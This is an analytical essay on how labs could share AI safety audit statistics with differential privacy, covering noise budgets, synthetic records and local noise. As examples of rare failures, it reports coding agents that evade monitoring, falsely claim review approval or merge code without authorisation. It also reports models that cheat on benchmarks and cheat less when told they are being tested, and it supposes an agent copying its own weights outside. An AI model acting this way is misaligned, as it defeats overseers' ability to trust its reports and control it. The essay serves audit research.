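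Such a file would be awkward to use. Negative weights could give a category a failure rate of −4%, and many statistical programs reject them. The file would also need a row for every possible combination of attributes, because dropping the rows with small weights can bring back the systematic errors. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, that would be about a million rows.

An auditor who sets priorities still faces the trade-off but can choose which figures will be less accurate. The auditor might rank the overall failure rate first, then a few dangerous categories named in advance, and accept larger errors in the remaining cells.

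Abowd, who was involved in the census work from the start, argues for making the choice even earlier. He thinks the Bureau could have designed its redistricting tables to need fewer noisy measurements and no fitting. This would have removed the bias that fitting introduces and let the Bureau state how much error the privacy noise added to each published figure. A lab could do the same if it and the auditor agreed on a short list of tables, but the auditor would lose the freedom to explore.

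### Exploring synthetic records and checking the real data

An auditor can explore synthetic records and still get accurate final figures if the lab keeps the real records on a server that runs approved calculations. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) explains that such a server is needed because people who have only the synthetic data can't tell how much the synthesis changed their results.

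A validation server runs the analyst's code on the real data and returns the result, usually with noise added. A verification server returns only a measure of how close the synthetic result is to the real one. Because that measure also reveals something about the real records, *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Lin and Reiter, 2024) presents one that satisfies differential privacy. In simulations of population totals and means, this measure gave useful information about the quality of the synthetic results.

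The Census Bureau ran a validation service for two experimental synthetic databases until September 2022. Staff had to review each result before release, which was slow. Researchers have since tried to automate the review with differential privacy.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service have run the longest attempt, which uses US tax data. The team built its first prototype in 2020–2021 and had a second working in early 2024, according to McDonald (2024). Slides by Tyagi show user testing and work on a third version continuing until 2029.

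In the second prototype, researchers write code against synthetic data and submit it to run on the confidential data. They see noisy results first, and publishing any of them uses a separate public-release budget. Tyagi reports that people who tested the first version asked for more control over their budgets. The second prototype doesn't meet the strict definition of differential privacy. Burman (2024) describes it as using a more flexible relaxation, in which the noise depends on how sensitive an estimate is to outliers.

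In *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses*, Barrientos, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested private methods on tax and survey records and found them accurate enough for counts, means and percentiles, but not for most regressions. In one of the better regressions, each extra year of education went with 17.5% higher earnings in the confidential data. At ε = 1, the best private method gave estimates between 12.0% and 23.5% in nine runs out of ten. At ε = 5, the range narrowed to 16.1% to 19.0%.

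Regression is still a problem. In slides from February 2026, *Benchmarking DP Linear Regression Methods for Statistical Inference*, Williams, Barrientos and colleagues report that the Urban Institute is still working to add regression to the server. In their simulations, the sample size, privacy budget and sensitivity mattered more than the choice of method. An auditor who mainly wants failure counts would avoid most of these difficulties.

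Potential users have been cautious. *The Case for Researching Applied Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Bowen, Snoke and colleagues) describes a survey of more than 1,000 economists, who generally had low tolerance for added error and would rather lose access to data than get private results with large errors. In *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* (2024), every expert interviewed wanted validation against real data, and most would consider private synthetic data only as a last resort.

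The most direct evidence on how often synthetic findings hold up against real records comes from *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, where the average was only 36%. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) gave four researchers synthetic records based on Japanese school data from three yearly groups of 120 pupils, and let them submit code to run on the real records. The study involved just 25 requests, and the data were a hard case because they had many variables and few pupils. Findings from a synthetic version of a test file with 10,000 conversations and a few labels each should hold up more often.

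*ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) describes what appears to be the same exercise from the users' side. The participants asked for real-data checks more often as the weeks passed, and they thought findings from synthetic data alone were unfit to publish.

The checks in this system added no noise, so the process as a whole has no differential privacy guarantee. Ito and colleagues simulated attacks that try to tell whether a given pupil is in the data, and judged the added risk moderate. The risk depended more on the type of analysis than on the amount of output. One participant used a causal-discovery method sensitive to outliers, and those requests leaked noticeably more than the others.

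### The cost of 10 or 100 follow-up questions

Each follow-up question to a private query server uses some of the privacy budget. Suppose a lab allows a total ε of 1 for the file of 10,000 conversations and uses half for synthetic records and half for questions about the real data. The table shows the range that would contain the noise in each count 95% of the time. The last column uses Gaussian noise and the tighter composition rule of concentrated differential privacy, with a δ of one in a million.

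| Follow-up questions | ε for each | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | ±12 | ±29 |
| 10 | 0.05 | ±60 | ±66 |
| 100 | 0.005 | ±600 | ±208 |
| 100, non-overlapping | 0.5 | ±6 | ±21 |

The self-harm category, for example, has 45 failures in 300 conversations, a rate of 15%. If the number of conversations is public and the auditor asks only two questions, the answer will usually imply a rate between 11% and 19%. With ten questions, the range runs from zero to 35%. With 100 questions, either type of noise is larger than the file's total of 120 failures.

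Non-overlapping questions are an exception, because each answer can use the full ε of 0.5, so an auditor should combine questions into tables where possible. The auditor has to plan this in advance, because the server can't restore budget already used on questions that would have fitted into one table.

A larger test file also helps. In a file 100 times as large, the self-harm category would have 4,500 failures in 30,000 conversations. With ten questions, the noise of ±60 would shift the failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Even with 100 questions, Laplace noise would shift it by 2 points.

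In small files, the auditor can search the synthetic records for suspicious categories and save queries on the real records for two or three final checks. But the search may miss a category whose failures were lost in fitting the synthetic data, and the auditor won't find it with a later query unless they already had a reason to check it.

### Confidence intervals from synthetic records

An auditor usually wants to know how often the model fails in general, and the test conversations are only a sample of its behaviour. With 120 failures in 10,000 real conversations, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of ±21 failures, or a failure rate between 0.99% and 1.41%.

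When applied to synthetic records, the same formula gives an interval that is too narrow, because it treats each row as a real observation and ignores the privacy noise. Suppose the lab used ε = 0.1 for the total. The sampling variance is about 119 and the privacy noise adds 200, so the correct interval is about ±36 failures. The standard interval would contain the true rate only about 79% of the time.

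The problem gets worse if the lab generates more rows. With 100,000 synthetic conversations, the standard formula would give an interval about a third as wide as the one from the 10,000 real conversations, although the extra rows contain no new information.

Noise-aware inference includes both sources of error. For a single noisy count, the auditor can simply add the two variances, as above. For records that have gone through a fitting step, simulation is more practical:

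1. The auditor estimates the failure rates from the release and uses them to simulate many test files of the original size.
2. For each simulated file, the auditor adds fresh noise of the published scale and runs the lab's fitting method.
3. The auditor calculates the figure of interest each time and compares it with the rate used in the simulation. The spread of the differences gives the width of the interval, and their average shows any bias from the fitting.

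To run the simulation, the auditor needs the noise scale, the fitting code and, ideally, the noisy answers. The simulation also depends on the estimated rates being roughly right, which is doubtful when the fitting has set a category's failure count to zero even though the category had failures.

Barrientos and colleagues measured how much this type of correction matters for regression on noisy statistics. They checked how often a private estimate had the same sign and statistical significance as the confidential one, with overlapping confidence intervals. For the effect of education at ε = 1, intervals that ignored the privacy noise passed this check 24% of the time. Intervals that used simulation to account for the noise passed 86% of the time, but were typically about 15 times as wide as the confidential ones. At ε = 5, the pass rates were 62% and 93%, and the simulated intervals were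 about 4 times as wide.

A lab might try to show the uncertainty by publishing several synthetic files. If it makes them all from the same noisy answers, they share a privacy error, and the differences between the files will understate that error. Adding separate noise for each file would reveal the error, but the lab would have to split the privacy budget among the files, so each would be noisier.

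## Do AI safety statistics fall into the costly case?

Many AI safety statistics do. Synthetic records lose accuracy when most categories in a table are empty. Safety tables are often mostly empty because serious failures are rare and auditors split them by topic, language and type of attack to find out where they happen. Tables that count common failures in a few broad groups lose much less accuracy.

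### How rare failures are, and how they cluster

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents for two behaviours, evading monitoring and misrepresenting success. Severe cases of each turned up in around 2% of sessions, or about 170. In some, an agent merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. An auditor who sorted 170 such cases by 20 kinds of task and 25 customers would have 500 categories, at least 330 of them empty.

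In one public collection of complaints, ordinary breakdowns quickly produce small counts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, labelled by an AI classifier. Overeagerness accounts for 1,566 of them and hidden backdoors for 15. Only 121 reports describe severe harm. Sorting those 121 by the 13 listed types and the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026 would take 234 categories, and most would probably be empty because two types make up nearly two-thirds of all the labels. A report can also carry several labels, so one report changes several counts and a private table would need extra noise.

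Failures also cluster. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on an unfinished benchmark for cheating. The rate was close to zero in almost every test environment, and only two had a substantial number of cheating runs. This is close to the hard file in the theorem, where one category has a moderate count and the rest have nothing.

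### A test with 30 failures

A hypothetical test has 10,000 conversations in 1,000 categories, one for each combination of 25 topics, 10 languages and 4 styles of attack. The model fails 30 times. Twelve of the failures are in one category, the other 18 are each in a different category, and the remaining 981 categories have none. The category with 12 failures has 40 conversations, so the model fails there 30% of the time, compared with 0.3% overall. The number of conversations in each category is public because it is part of the test's design. The privacy budget is ε = 1.

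With separate noisy answers and an equal split of the budget, the noise has scale 2 and each figure is again typically off by 2.8 failures. The auditor would usually see a total between 24 and 36 and a bad-category count between 6 and 18.

If the lab instead adds noise of scale 1 to each category's count and clips negative counts to zero, each empty category gains half a failure on average. That adds about 490 false failures and raises the apparent failure rate from 0.3% to 5%. (The whole-number noise in the earlier clipping example would add about 420.) The false failures are spread over about half of the empty categories, so an auditor would see mild weaknesses in many categories when the model really has one serious weakness in a single category.

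Records fitted to the noisy total give the right overall failure rate but put most of the failures in the wrong categories. To bring the sum down to 30, the fitting subtracts about 7.4 from every noisy count and sets negative results to zero. The category with 12 failures ends up with about 5. The other 25 or so appear in roughly a dozen categories, nearly all of which had no failures. A category with a single real failure keeps a count above zero about 2% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for an empty one, so the records contain almost no information about the 18 lone failures.

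The reweighted fitting that did well on census tables would not help with this file. Its cutoff for separating real counts from noise would be about 22 here, so it would treat a count near 12 as probable noise.

### Searching for the worst category

Separate answers have a clear advantage if the auditor asked about the bad category before seeing any results. But if the auditor scans all 1,000 noisy answers for the worst one, the bad category ranks first only about a third of the time, because on average about one empty category shows 12 or more failures by chance. Fitted records do no better, because subtracting the same amount from every count leaves the ranking unchanged.

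Much of this difficulty comes from splitting the budget equally, and the auditor can negotiate a different split. The table below shows results for the same test under three splits. If a split includes no separate measurement of the total, the auditor adds up the noisy category values, including any negative ones.

| ε for the total | ε for the categories | Typical error in the total | Worst category ranks first |
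|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 93% |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 99% |

The middle row looks like the best choice for most audits. The total is a little less accurate, but the search nearly always works. Fitted records would also improve, showing about 8 failures in the bad category instead of 5. The improvement is this large only because 12 failures is near the limit of what the noise hides. If the worst category had five failures, a search would usually not find it under any of the three splits.

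A lab that accepts a small δ can keep empty categories empty. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022) analyses one version of the usual technique, which drops every category whose true count is zero, adds noise to the rest, and publishes only the noisy counts that reach a threshold.

The threshold has to be high enough that a category with a single record almost never appears, since its appearance would reveal that record. With Laplace noise, ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the threshold is about 14. No false failures appear, but all 18 lone failures disappear, and the category with 12 failures disappears about 94% of the time.

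Balcer and Vadhan instead build their short lists by keeping a fixed number of the largest noisy counts, which requires no δ. In this test, with the whole privacy budget used on the categories, a list of the top 19 would almost always include the bad category. It would also include about one of the 18 categories with a single failure and about 17 categories with none.

Google has used differential privacy on real conversations at a scale large enough to avoid most of these problems. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied how people use image generation in the Gemini chatbot. They sorted 2.1 million conversations into roughly 800 clusters and kept the total ε for all their statistics at or below 0.04, which is a very strong privacy guarantee. Clusters averaged about 2,500 conversations. Even if the whole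 ε had been used for one count per cluster, the noise would have been about ±75, or 3% of that average.

However, Tucker-Ray and colleagues were describing typical use. They dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations as an additional privacy protection, so a pattern that occurred once in 50,000 conversations would not appear in their results. Someone looking for a new kind of misuse would want the clusters they dropped.

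### Privacy noise and sampling error

Even when calculated from the real records, an estimate of a model's general failure rate has sampling error. With 30 failures, the typical sampling error is about 5.5, nearly twice the privacy noise of 2.8 in a separately released total. The typical combined error is about 6.2, so the noise widens the 95% interval for the failure rate only from 0.19–0.41% to 0.18–0.42%.

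Whether the sampling error or the privacy noise is larger depends on the number of failures. When failures are rare, a count of k failures has a sampling error of about √k. Noise of scale 2/ε has a typical size of √8/ε, so it is smaller than the sampling error once k exceeds 8/ε². That threshold is 8 failures at ε = 1 and 800 at ε = 0.1, and few tests for serious failures will produce 800.

In the bad category, with 12 failures in 40 conversations, the sampling error and the noise are nearly equal, at about 2.9 and 2.8 failures. An auditor with the real records could say that the model fails in 16% to 44% of conversations in that category. With a separate noisy answer, the range would be roughly 10% to 50%, which is wide but still far above the overall rate of 0.3%.

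Other errors can be much larger than the privacy error and harder to quantify. When peralice added a line to a test environment's prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but a change of 27 percentage points from one sentence makes a privacy error of 0.03 points on an overall rate seem unimportant.

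In *Don't worry, your data's noisy*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted uses this kind of comparison to argue that differential privacy reduces accuracy less than people fear. All data has some error, much of which can't be measured, whereas the distribution of privacy noise is public and analysts can include it in their intervals. Ted adds that analysts need to know exactly what was done to the data. Ted makes an exception for very small statistics, but suggests that anyone relying on those was already looking at statistical noise.

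That argument works well for separate noisy answers to questions about rates, but less well for synthetic records, because clipping and fitting bias the figures in a consistent direction, by an amount that depends on how many categories are really empty. The remark about small statistics also doesn't apply to safety, because a single conversation in which a model gave real help with a nerve agent would be useless for estimating a rate, but an auditor would very much want to know about it.

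### Coarse tables and common failures

A benchmark from December 2026 shows the opposite case. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, includes a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, at the bottom of the ranking.

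If each model had 1,000 runs, 40 in each of 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 would have cheated in 509. Clipping at ε = 1 would add at most 12.5 false failures on average, or 1.25 percentage points, even if no scenario had any real failures. Separately, noise would shift the total by about ±6 runs, or ±0.6 points. Each error is smaller than the uncertainty already in the results. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

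Fitted records also do well here. The largest noise among d empty categories is typically around (2/ε)·ln(d/2), which at ε = 1 is about 12 for 1,000 categories and 5 for 25. A scenario in which an agent cheated in 20 of 40 runs would therefore be easy to distinguish from one in which it never cheated. The estimated cheating rate in the first scenario would still be rough, since ±6 in 40 runs is ±15 percentage points.

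GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is harder to report accurately, even with the same 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% would mean about 8 cheating runs, probably with none in most scenarios, and clipping could raise the published rate to around 2%. The change is small in absolute terms, and Astra would probably still rank as safer than a model at 4.1%, but the published rate would be more than double the real one. This relative error grows as models improve, because safer models have more scenarios with no cheating.

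The conclusion also depends on the number of runs. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had just one variant, there would be 125 runs, and noise of ±6 runs would be ±4.8 percentage points, too much to distinguish between most of the leading models.

In all these cases, clipping adds about 1/(2ε) false failures per empty category, and the sampling error of F rare failures is about √F. The false failures therefore stay below the sampling error if the table has fewer than about 2ε√F empty categories. With 30 failures and ε = 1, the limit is about 11 empty categories, and the 1,000-category test has 981.

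Splitting the data can move it from one case to the other. Gray Swan counted 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) in what appears to be its latest public competition, held in November 2026. Sorting those successful attacks by the 26 models tested would produce a coarse table, in which clipping adds at most 13 false successes.

Sorting the same attacks by model and attacker produces about 117,000 categories. Of the 4,508 participants, 3,329 never succeeded, so at least 86,000 categories contain no successes. Clipping negative noisy counts to zero at ε = 1 would add more than 43,000 false successes and raise the overall success rate to at least 3.5%. The noise would protect only single attempts. Protecting all of a person's attempts would take far more noise, because participants averaged more than 1,200 each.

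### Which statistics lose accuracy

The statistics auditors request most often fall into three classes. The figures below are for the 1,000-category test at ε = 1 with the budget split equally, except where the table gives a different setting.

| Statistic | Separate noisy answers | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| **Little affected** | | |
| Overall failure rate | Off by 0.03 points | Same if fitted to the total; 5% instead of 0.3% if clipped |
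| Difference between two large groups | Well below sampling error | Usually survives, but ratios may not |
| **Affected** | | |
| Rate in a rare category named in advance | 12 failures, off by 2.8 | About 5 failures if fitted |
| Which category is worst | Right about 1 time in 3 | Same if fitted; right 99% of the time if clipped |
| **Ruled out by design** | | |
| Whether one particular transcript exists | Detected at most 14% of the time, with 5% false alarms | Same limit |

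A standard audit statistic is the difference between groups, such as the gap in average predictions that Goyal and colleagues studied. In a test with 5,000 conversations for each group and failure rates of 4% and 2%, the gap is 2 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 0.34 points. If the lab uses ε = 1 for the two counts, privacy noise adds a typical error of 0.04 points, which barely changes the total error.

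Synthetic records can preserve the difference between two groups' failure rates even when both rates are wrong. If 400 of 500 categories in each group are empty, clipping adds about 200 false failures to each group, and the rates become roughly 8% and 6%, still about 2 points apart. But the first group's rate is now only a third higher than the second's, when it should be double, so an auditor who reports ratios would badly understate the disparity. The difference also becomes unreliable if one group has many more empty categories than the other.

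Group size affects accuracy more than the type of statistic does. Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap from 4 to 100 queries, without privacy noise. If a lab released differentially private counts for 100 conversations, 50 in each group, the noise alone would add an error of about 4 percentage points to the estimated gap.

### Why no private release can confirm a single event

The last class follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose an auditor suspects that there is one catastrophic transcript, in which an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, and decides in advance which published results would count as an alarm. The guarantee covers every set of outputs, so the probability of an alarm with the transcript in the file is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ.

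If the auditor tolerates false alarms 5% of the time, then at ε = 1 the chance of a true alarm is at most 2.72 × 5%, or 13.6%. A simple noisy count already reaches this limit, and no other method of release, including records and lookup tools, can exceed it, however the auditor analyzes the output.

Several similar events are easier to find than one. The table gives the chance that a noisy count triggers the alarm when the lab uses the whole ε of 1 on the categories. In both columns, the chance of any false alarm is 5%.

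| Failures in the category | One category, named in advance | Search of all 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.8% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

So an auditor who knows where to look needs about five events to confirm that they occurred, and one who has to search needs about twelve. A higher ε would help. At ε = 5, an auditor could use a noisy count in a named category to detect a single transcript 97% of the time. But anyone else could detect a single private conversation just as reliably, because the same method works for an auditor and an attacker.

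*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) called outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". It proposed asking how many outliers there are in a given part of the data, or which parts contain the most. An auditor could similarly ask how many transcripts a severity classifier flagged in each topic. Those counts could reveal a pattern of incidents, but they would not reveal an isolated incident.

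A lab also can't use a private release to prove that an incident never happened. Even if the lab uses its whole ε of 1 on one count, a published zero is still 37% as likely with one incident in the file as with none. The release is still good evidence about how often such incidents occur. An exact count of zero failures in 10,000 real conversations would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.030%. If the lab instead publishes a noisy count with ε = 1 and the result is zero, the bound rises only to 0.036%. A noisy result of 2 would raise it to about 0.066%, even if the true count was zero.

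## What happens if each real record is noised separately?

In the releases compared so far, the lab counts first and adds noise afterwards. Randomised response adds noise to each record's label before anyone counts. The auditor gets one row for every real conversation, but the total is far less accurate. In the test with 30 failures in 10,000 conversations, the total's typical error at ε = 1 is about 96 failures, compared with 1.4 for a single Laplace answer at the same ε.

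### Flipping pass and fail labels

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, where people may answer more honestly if they can later blame an embarrassing answer on chance. At a given ε, the method keeps the true label with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it with probability q = 1 − p. The ratio of p to q is e^ε, so any published label is at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other. This is a form of local differential privacy, which *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes as each contributor adding noise to their own data before releasing it.

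At ε = 1, q is 0.269. About 8 of the 30 real failures become passes, and about 2,681 of the 9,970 passes become failures. The file shows roughly 2,703 failures, of which 22 are real. That means 0.8% of the rows marked as failures are real failures, compared with 0.3% of all rows, so the marks hardly help an auditor choose which conversations to investigate.

To correct the total, the auditor works back from I, the number of rows marked as failures. If F of the n records are real failures, I is nq + F(p − q) on average, which gives the estimate:

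F̂ = (I − nq)/(p − q).

*Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) gives this estimator and its variance, npq/(p − q)². The estimator is right on average, and with the values of p and q above, its variance simplifies to n·e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

In the example, the number of marked rows typically varies by about 44. Dividing this by p − q (0.46) gives an error of about 96 failures. The estimate usually falls between −158 and 218 and is negative about 38% of the time.

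*Bit-efficient Numerical Aggregation and Stronger Privacy for Trust in Federated Analytics* (2021) points out that the noise has the same variance whatever the true failure rate, so it doesn't shrink when failures are rare. When a model nearly always passes, almost all the noise comes from flipped passes. If an auditor accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the file must contain about 320 failures for the auditor to have a 95% chance of detecting that there are any, compared with five under a central noisy count.

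### How many records it takes

The typical error in the number of failures is 0.96·√n at ε = 1, so it grows with the file, but more slowly. The table shows this for a true failure rate of 0.3%.

| Records | Real failures | Randomised response: error in the total | Error in the rate | One Laplace answer: error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 96 | 0.96 points | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 303 | 0.30 points | 1.4 |
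| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 960 | 0.10 points | 1.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 30,000 | 3,034 | 0.03 points | 1.4 |

According to *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), the flipping probabilities above give the lowest variance of any two-answer method with the same local guarantee. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages*, cite proofs that every local method of counting has an error at least on the order of √n.

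Suppose an auditor can use an estimate whose typical error is at most a quarter of the true rate f. Leaving aside sampling error, at ε = 1 this takes about 14.7/f² records:

- 1.6 million records for a failure rate of 0.3%
- 102,000 for a rate of 1.2%
- 5,900 for a rate of 5%

With 10,000 records, the rate has to be at least 3.8%. Under a weaker guarantee of ε = 5, only about 12,000 records are needed for a rate of 0.3%.

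Randomised response can therefore work for common failures. If each model in Gray Swan's cheating benchmark again had 1,000 runs, the typical error at ε = 1 would be 3 percentage points. An auditor could easily tell Grok 4.7 from Gemini 4 Neon, whose cheating rates are 43 points apart, but not GPT-6.2 Astra from Claude Opus 5.5, whose rates are about 3 points apart.

It also does better in small categories than you would expect from the error in the total, because only the records in a category add noise to its count. For the category with 12 failures in 40 conversations, the typical error is about 6. If the other 999 categories had 10 conversations each, this category would rank first in a search about half the time. With central noise and the whole ε of 1 used for the categories, it would rank first 99% of the time.

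### Why this is a different loss

This loss occurs because the estimated total contains 10,000 separate draws of noise, one for each record, while a central answer contains only one. The consistency requirement that makes synthetic records less accurate does not contribute to this loss.

The error of 96 remains even though the corrected estimates from randomised response can be negative and the category estimates add up exactly to the estimated total. The error would be the same if the test had only one category, while synthetic records would lose almost no accuracy in that case. The loss from local noise depends on the number of records, not the number of empty categories.

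Local noise makes the most sense when nobody should hold the exact labels. For example, hundreds of companies might each report whether an AI agent had deceived them, without wanting the developer or the auditor to know any individual company's answer. A lab that ran the test itself already has every label, so with local noise it would lose a lot of accuracy and gain little except a file of real rows.

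### Shuffling the records

An intermediary can recover much of the lost accuracy by removing names and other identifiers from the noisy records and shuffling the records before passing them to the auditor. Someone looking for one company's answer then won't know which record to look at, so each company can add less noise.

Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model*, prove a formula for the gain. If each record has a local guarantee of ε₀, then the shuffled file has an ε of at most a constant times

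min(ε₀, 1) · e^(ε₀) · √(log(1/δ)/n),

provided that ε₀ isn't too large for the size of the file. The √n in the denominator means that a larger file gives each record more cover. The guarantee now needs a δ above zero.

Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues calculated the error for 10,000 records at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. Their figures imply that shuffled randomised response is typically off by about 5.7 failures, instead of 96. That error corresponds to flipping only about 32 of the 10,000 labels. In the example, roughly half the rows marked as failures would then be real failures.

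*Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) studies this setting as files grow, with ε and δ fixed. The expected number of flipped labels approaches a constant, so the error would stay near 5.7 even with a million records. The paper also shows that randomised response is not always the best method when each person sends one message, although in the one worked example a better method reduces squared error by only about 1.5%.

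Sending more than one message can reduce the error further. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues designed a protocol in which participants occasionally send extra messages that mostly cancel out in the total. When they set its error at 20% above that of central noise, or about 1.6 failures, participants sent only 0.04 extra messages each on average.

These results are for a single pass or fail label. A row that still includes the conversation is easy to recognise, so shuffling wouldn't hide it. Even adding a category makes the problem much harder. Balle and colleagues analyse a method that replaces each record, with probability γ, by a random one of k possible kinds. For ε up to 1, their theorem guarantees privacy if γ is the larger of

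14k·log(2/δ)/((n − 1)ε²) and 27k/((n − 1)ε),

and this value is below 1. With 1,000 kinds of record, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the file needs more than 203,000 records to meet the condition at all, and about 2 million to leave 90% of them unchanged. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a tighter analysis may allow smaller files. But a test with 10,000 records misses it by a factor of 20.

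Shuffling also requires more trust than purely local noise. The intermediary must not show the auditor the original order, and the participants must not reveal their noisy answers. Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026), in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, give an example with 600,000 participants in which 10% share their answers with the data collector. The collector can remove those answers from the file, which can raise ε for everyone else from 1 to 7.2. Murakami and colleagues avoid this by having the shuffler discard some records and add dummy ones, so the noise again comes from one central place. They run the shuffler on secure hardware so that its operator can't see the data.

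### Rewriting each transcript

Some researchers have applied local differential privacy to whole texts, using a language model to rewrite each one with noise. The strict guarantee is very demanding. For any two original texts x and y, and any rewritten text z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) = z].

At ε = 1, a transcript with working instructions for a nerve agent can therefore be at most 2.72 times as likely to produce any given rewritten text as a request for a cake recipe, and vice versa. Post-processing can't weaken this guarantee, so a pass or fail label that the auditor assigns from the rewritten text can't be more reliable than one from randomised response with the same ε. An auditor who counted failures in 10,000 rewritten transcripts would again have a typical error of at least 96 transcripts.

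Researchers therefore use far larger values of ε. Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, worked with DP-BART, which converts a text into a list of numbers, limits their size and adds Gaussian noise. A decoder then writes a new text from the noisy numbers. The decoder had learned from noise-free numbers, so its output was often incoherent.

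To improve it, they showed 294 people original texts of 50 to 100 words, each with three privately rewritten versions, and asked which version was most acceptable. They used the answers to train the decoder in nine ways, some of which added preferences from automatic scores or another language model. They tested the resulting decoders on Reddit posts about mental health and on Trustpilot and Yelp reviews.

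The table shows the best score among the nine versions on each measure. Similarity measures how close the rewritten text is in meaning to the original, and identical texts score 1. An AI judge gave the leakage scores, and higher scores mean that less personal information remained.

| ε | Similarity, three datasets | Leakage score, Reddit posts | Size of e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.96 | 109 digits |
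| 750 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.63 | 326 digits |
| 1,500 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.63 | 652 digits |

Training improved similarity by more than one standard deviation at ε = 250, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation at ε = 1,500. The leakage scores for the two sets of reviews stayed above 0.95 throughout, so leakage from rewritten text seems to depend heavily on the kind of text.

At these values, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. A release at ε = 250 could make someone almost certain that a particular text was the original, even if they had initially given it only a one in 10^100 chance.

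At ε = 1,500, a method with a 50,000-word vocabulary can satisfy the definition while publishing a 100-word text exactly as written, except for a negligible chance of publishing 100 random words instead. At ε = 250, a method could do the same with the first 20 words of every text. DP-BART hides more than this, but the evidence comes from tests such as the leakage scores, and a stronger attack might find more leakage. Murakami and colleagues cite a norm that ε should ideally be at most 1 and should not exceed 5 or 10.

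Another method, DP-ST, reaches lower values by weakening the definition. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describe how it works:

1. Software reduces the text to short statements with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "I enjoyed experience".
2. DP-ST finds the group of similar statements closest to each one, in a collection of about 13 million taken from public web pages.
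3. It replaces the original statement with one picked at random from that group, favouring those closest in meaning.
4. A language model turns the new statements into a readable text.

DP-ST was compared with six versions of existing methods on five datasets, with every method given the same ε for a document of average length. The ε was 0.1, 0.5 or 1 per word, so a 100-word text had a total ε of 10, 50 or 100. By the study's measure, DP-ST was the only method whose gain in privacy outweighed its loss of quality on average.

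However, DP-ST's guarantee applies only within a group of similar statements. The groups average 67 to 268 statements, depending on the setting. DP-ST adds no noise when it chooses the group, so the output can reveal what a statement was about, which may be the sensitive part of a safety transcript. If the software finds no statements in a text, DP-ST returns the text unchanged.

The rewritten texts also lose details that an auditor would need. In one example, a customer praised a company's photo books, mentioned owning six and called the price competitive. The rewritten review left out the company, the number and the price, and described "a great experience for young person". If DP-ST rewrote a transcript about a dangerous chemical the same way, the auditor might learn that the conversation was about chemistry but not whether the model had given a working recipe.

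## Can whole transcripts be shared this way?

A lab can release synthetic transcripts with a differential privacy guarantee, but current methods preserve the style and common topics of real conversations far better than the specific facts an auditor would look for. Even when records contain only labels, accurate synthetic versions can take too long to compute if each record has many attributes.

### Computing time

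Suppose each of 10,000 conversations has 100 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is in English and whether the model refused. An auditor who wants a table for every pair of attributes needs 4,950 tables, with 19,800 counts in total. The lab can release these counts with Gaussian noise, which a computer can add in under a second. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the noise gives each count a typical error of about 380 conversations, or 3.8% of the file.

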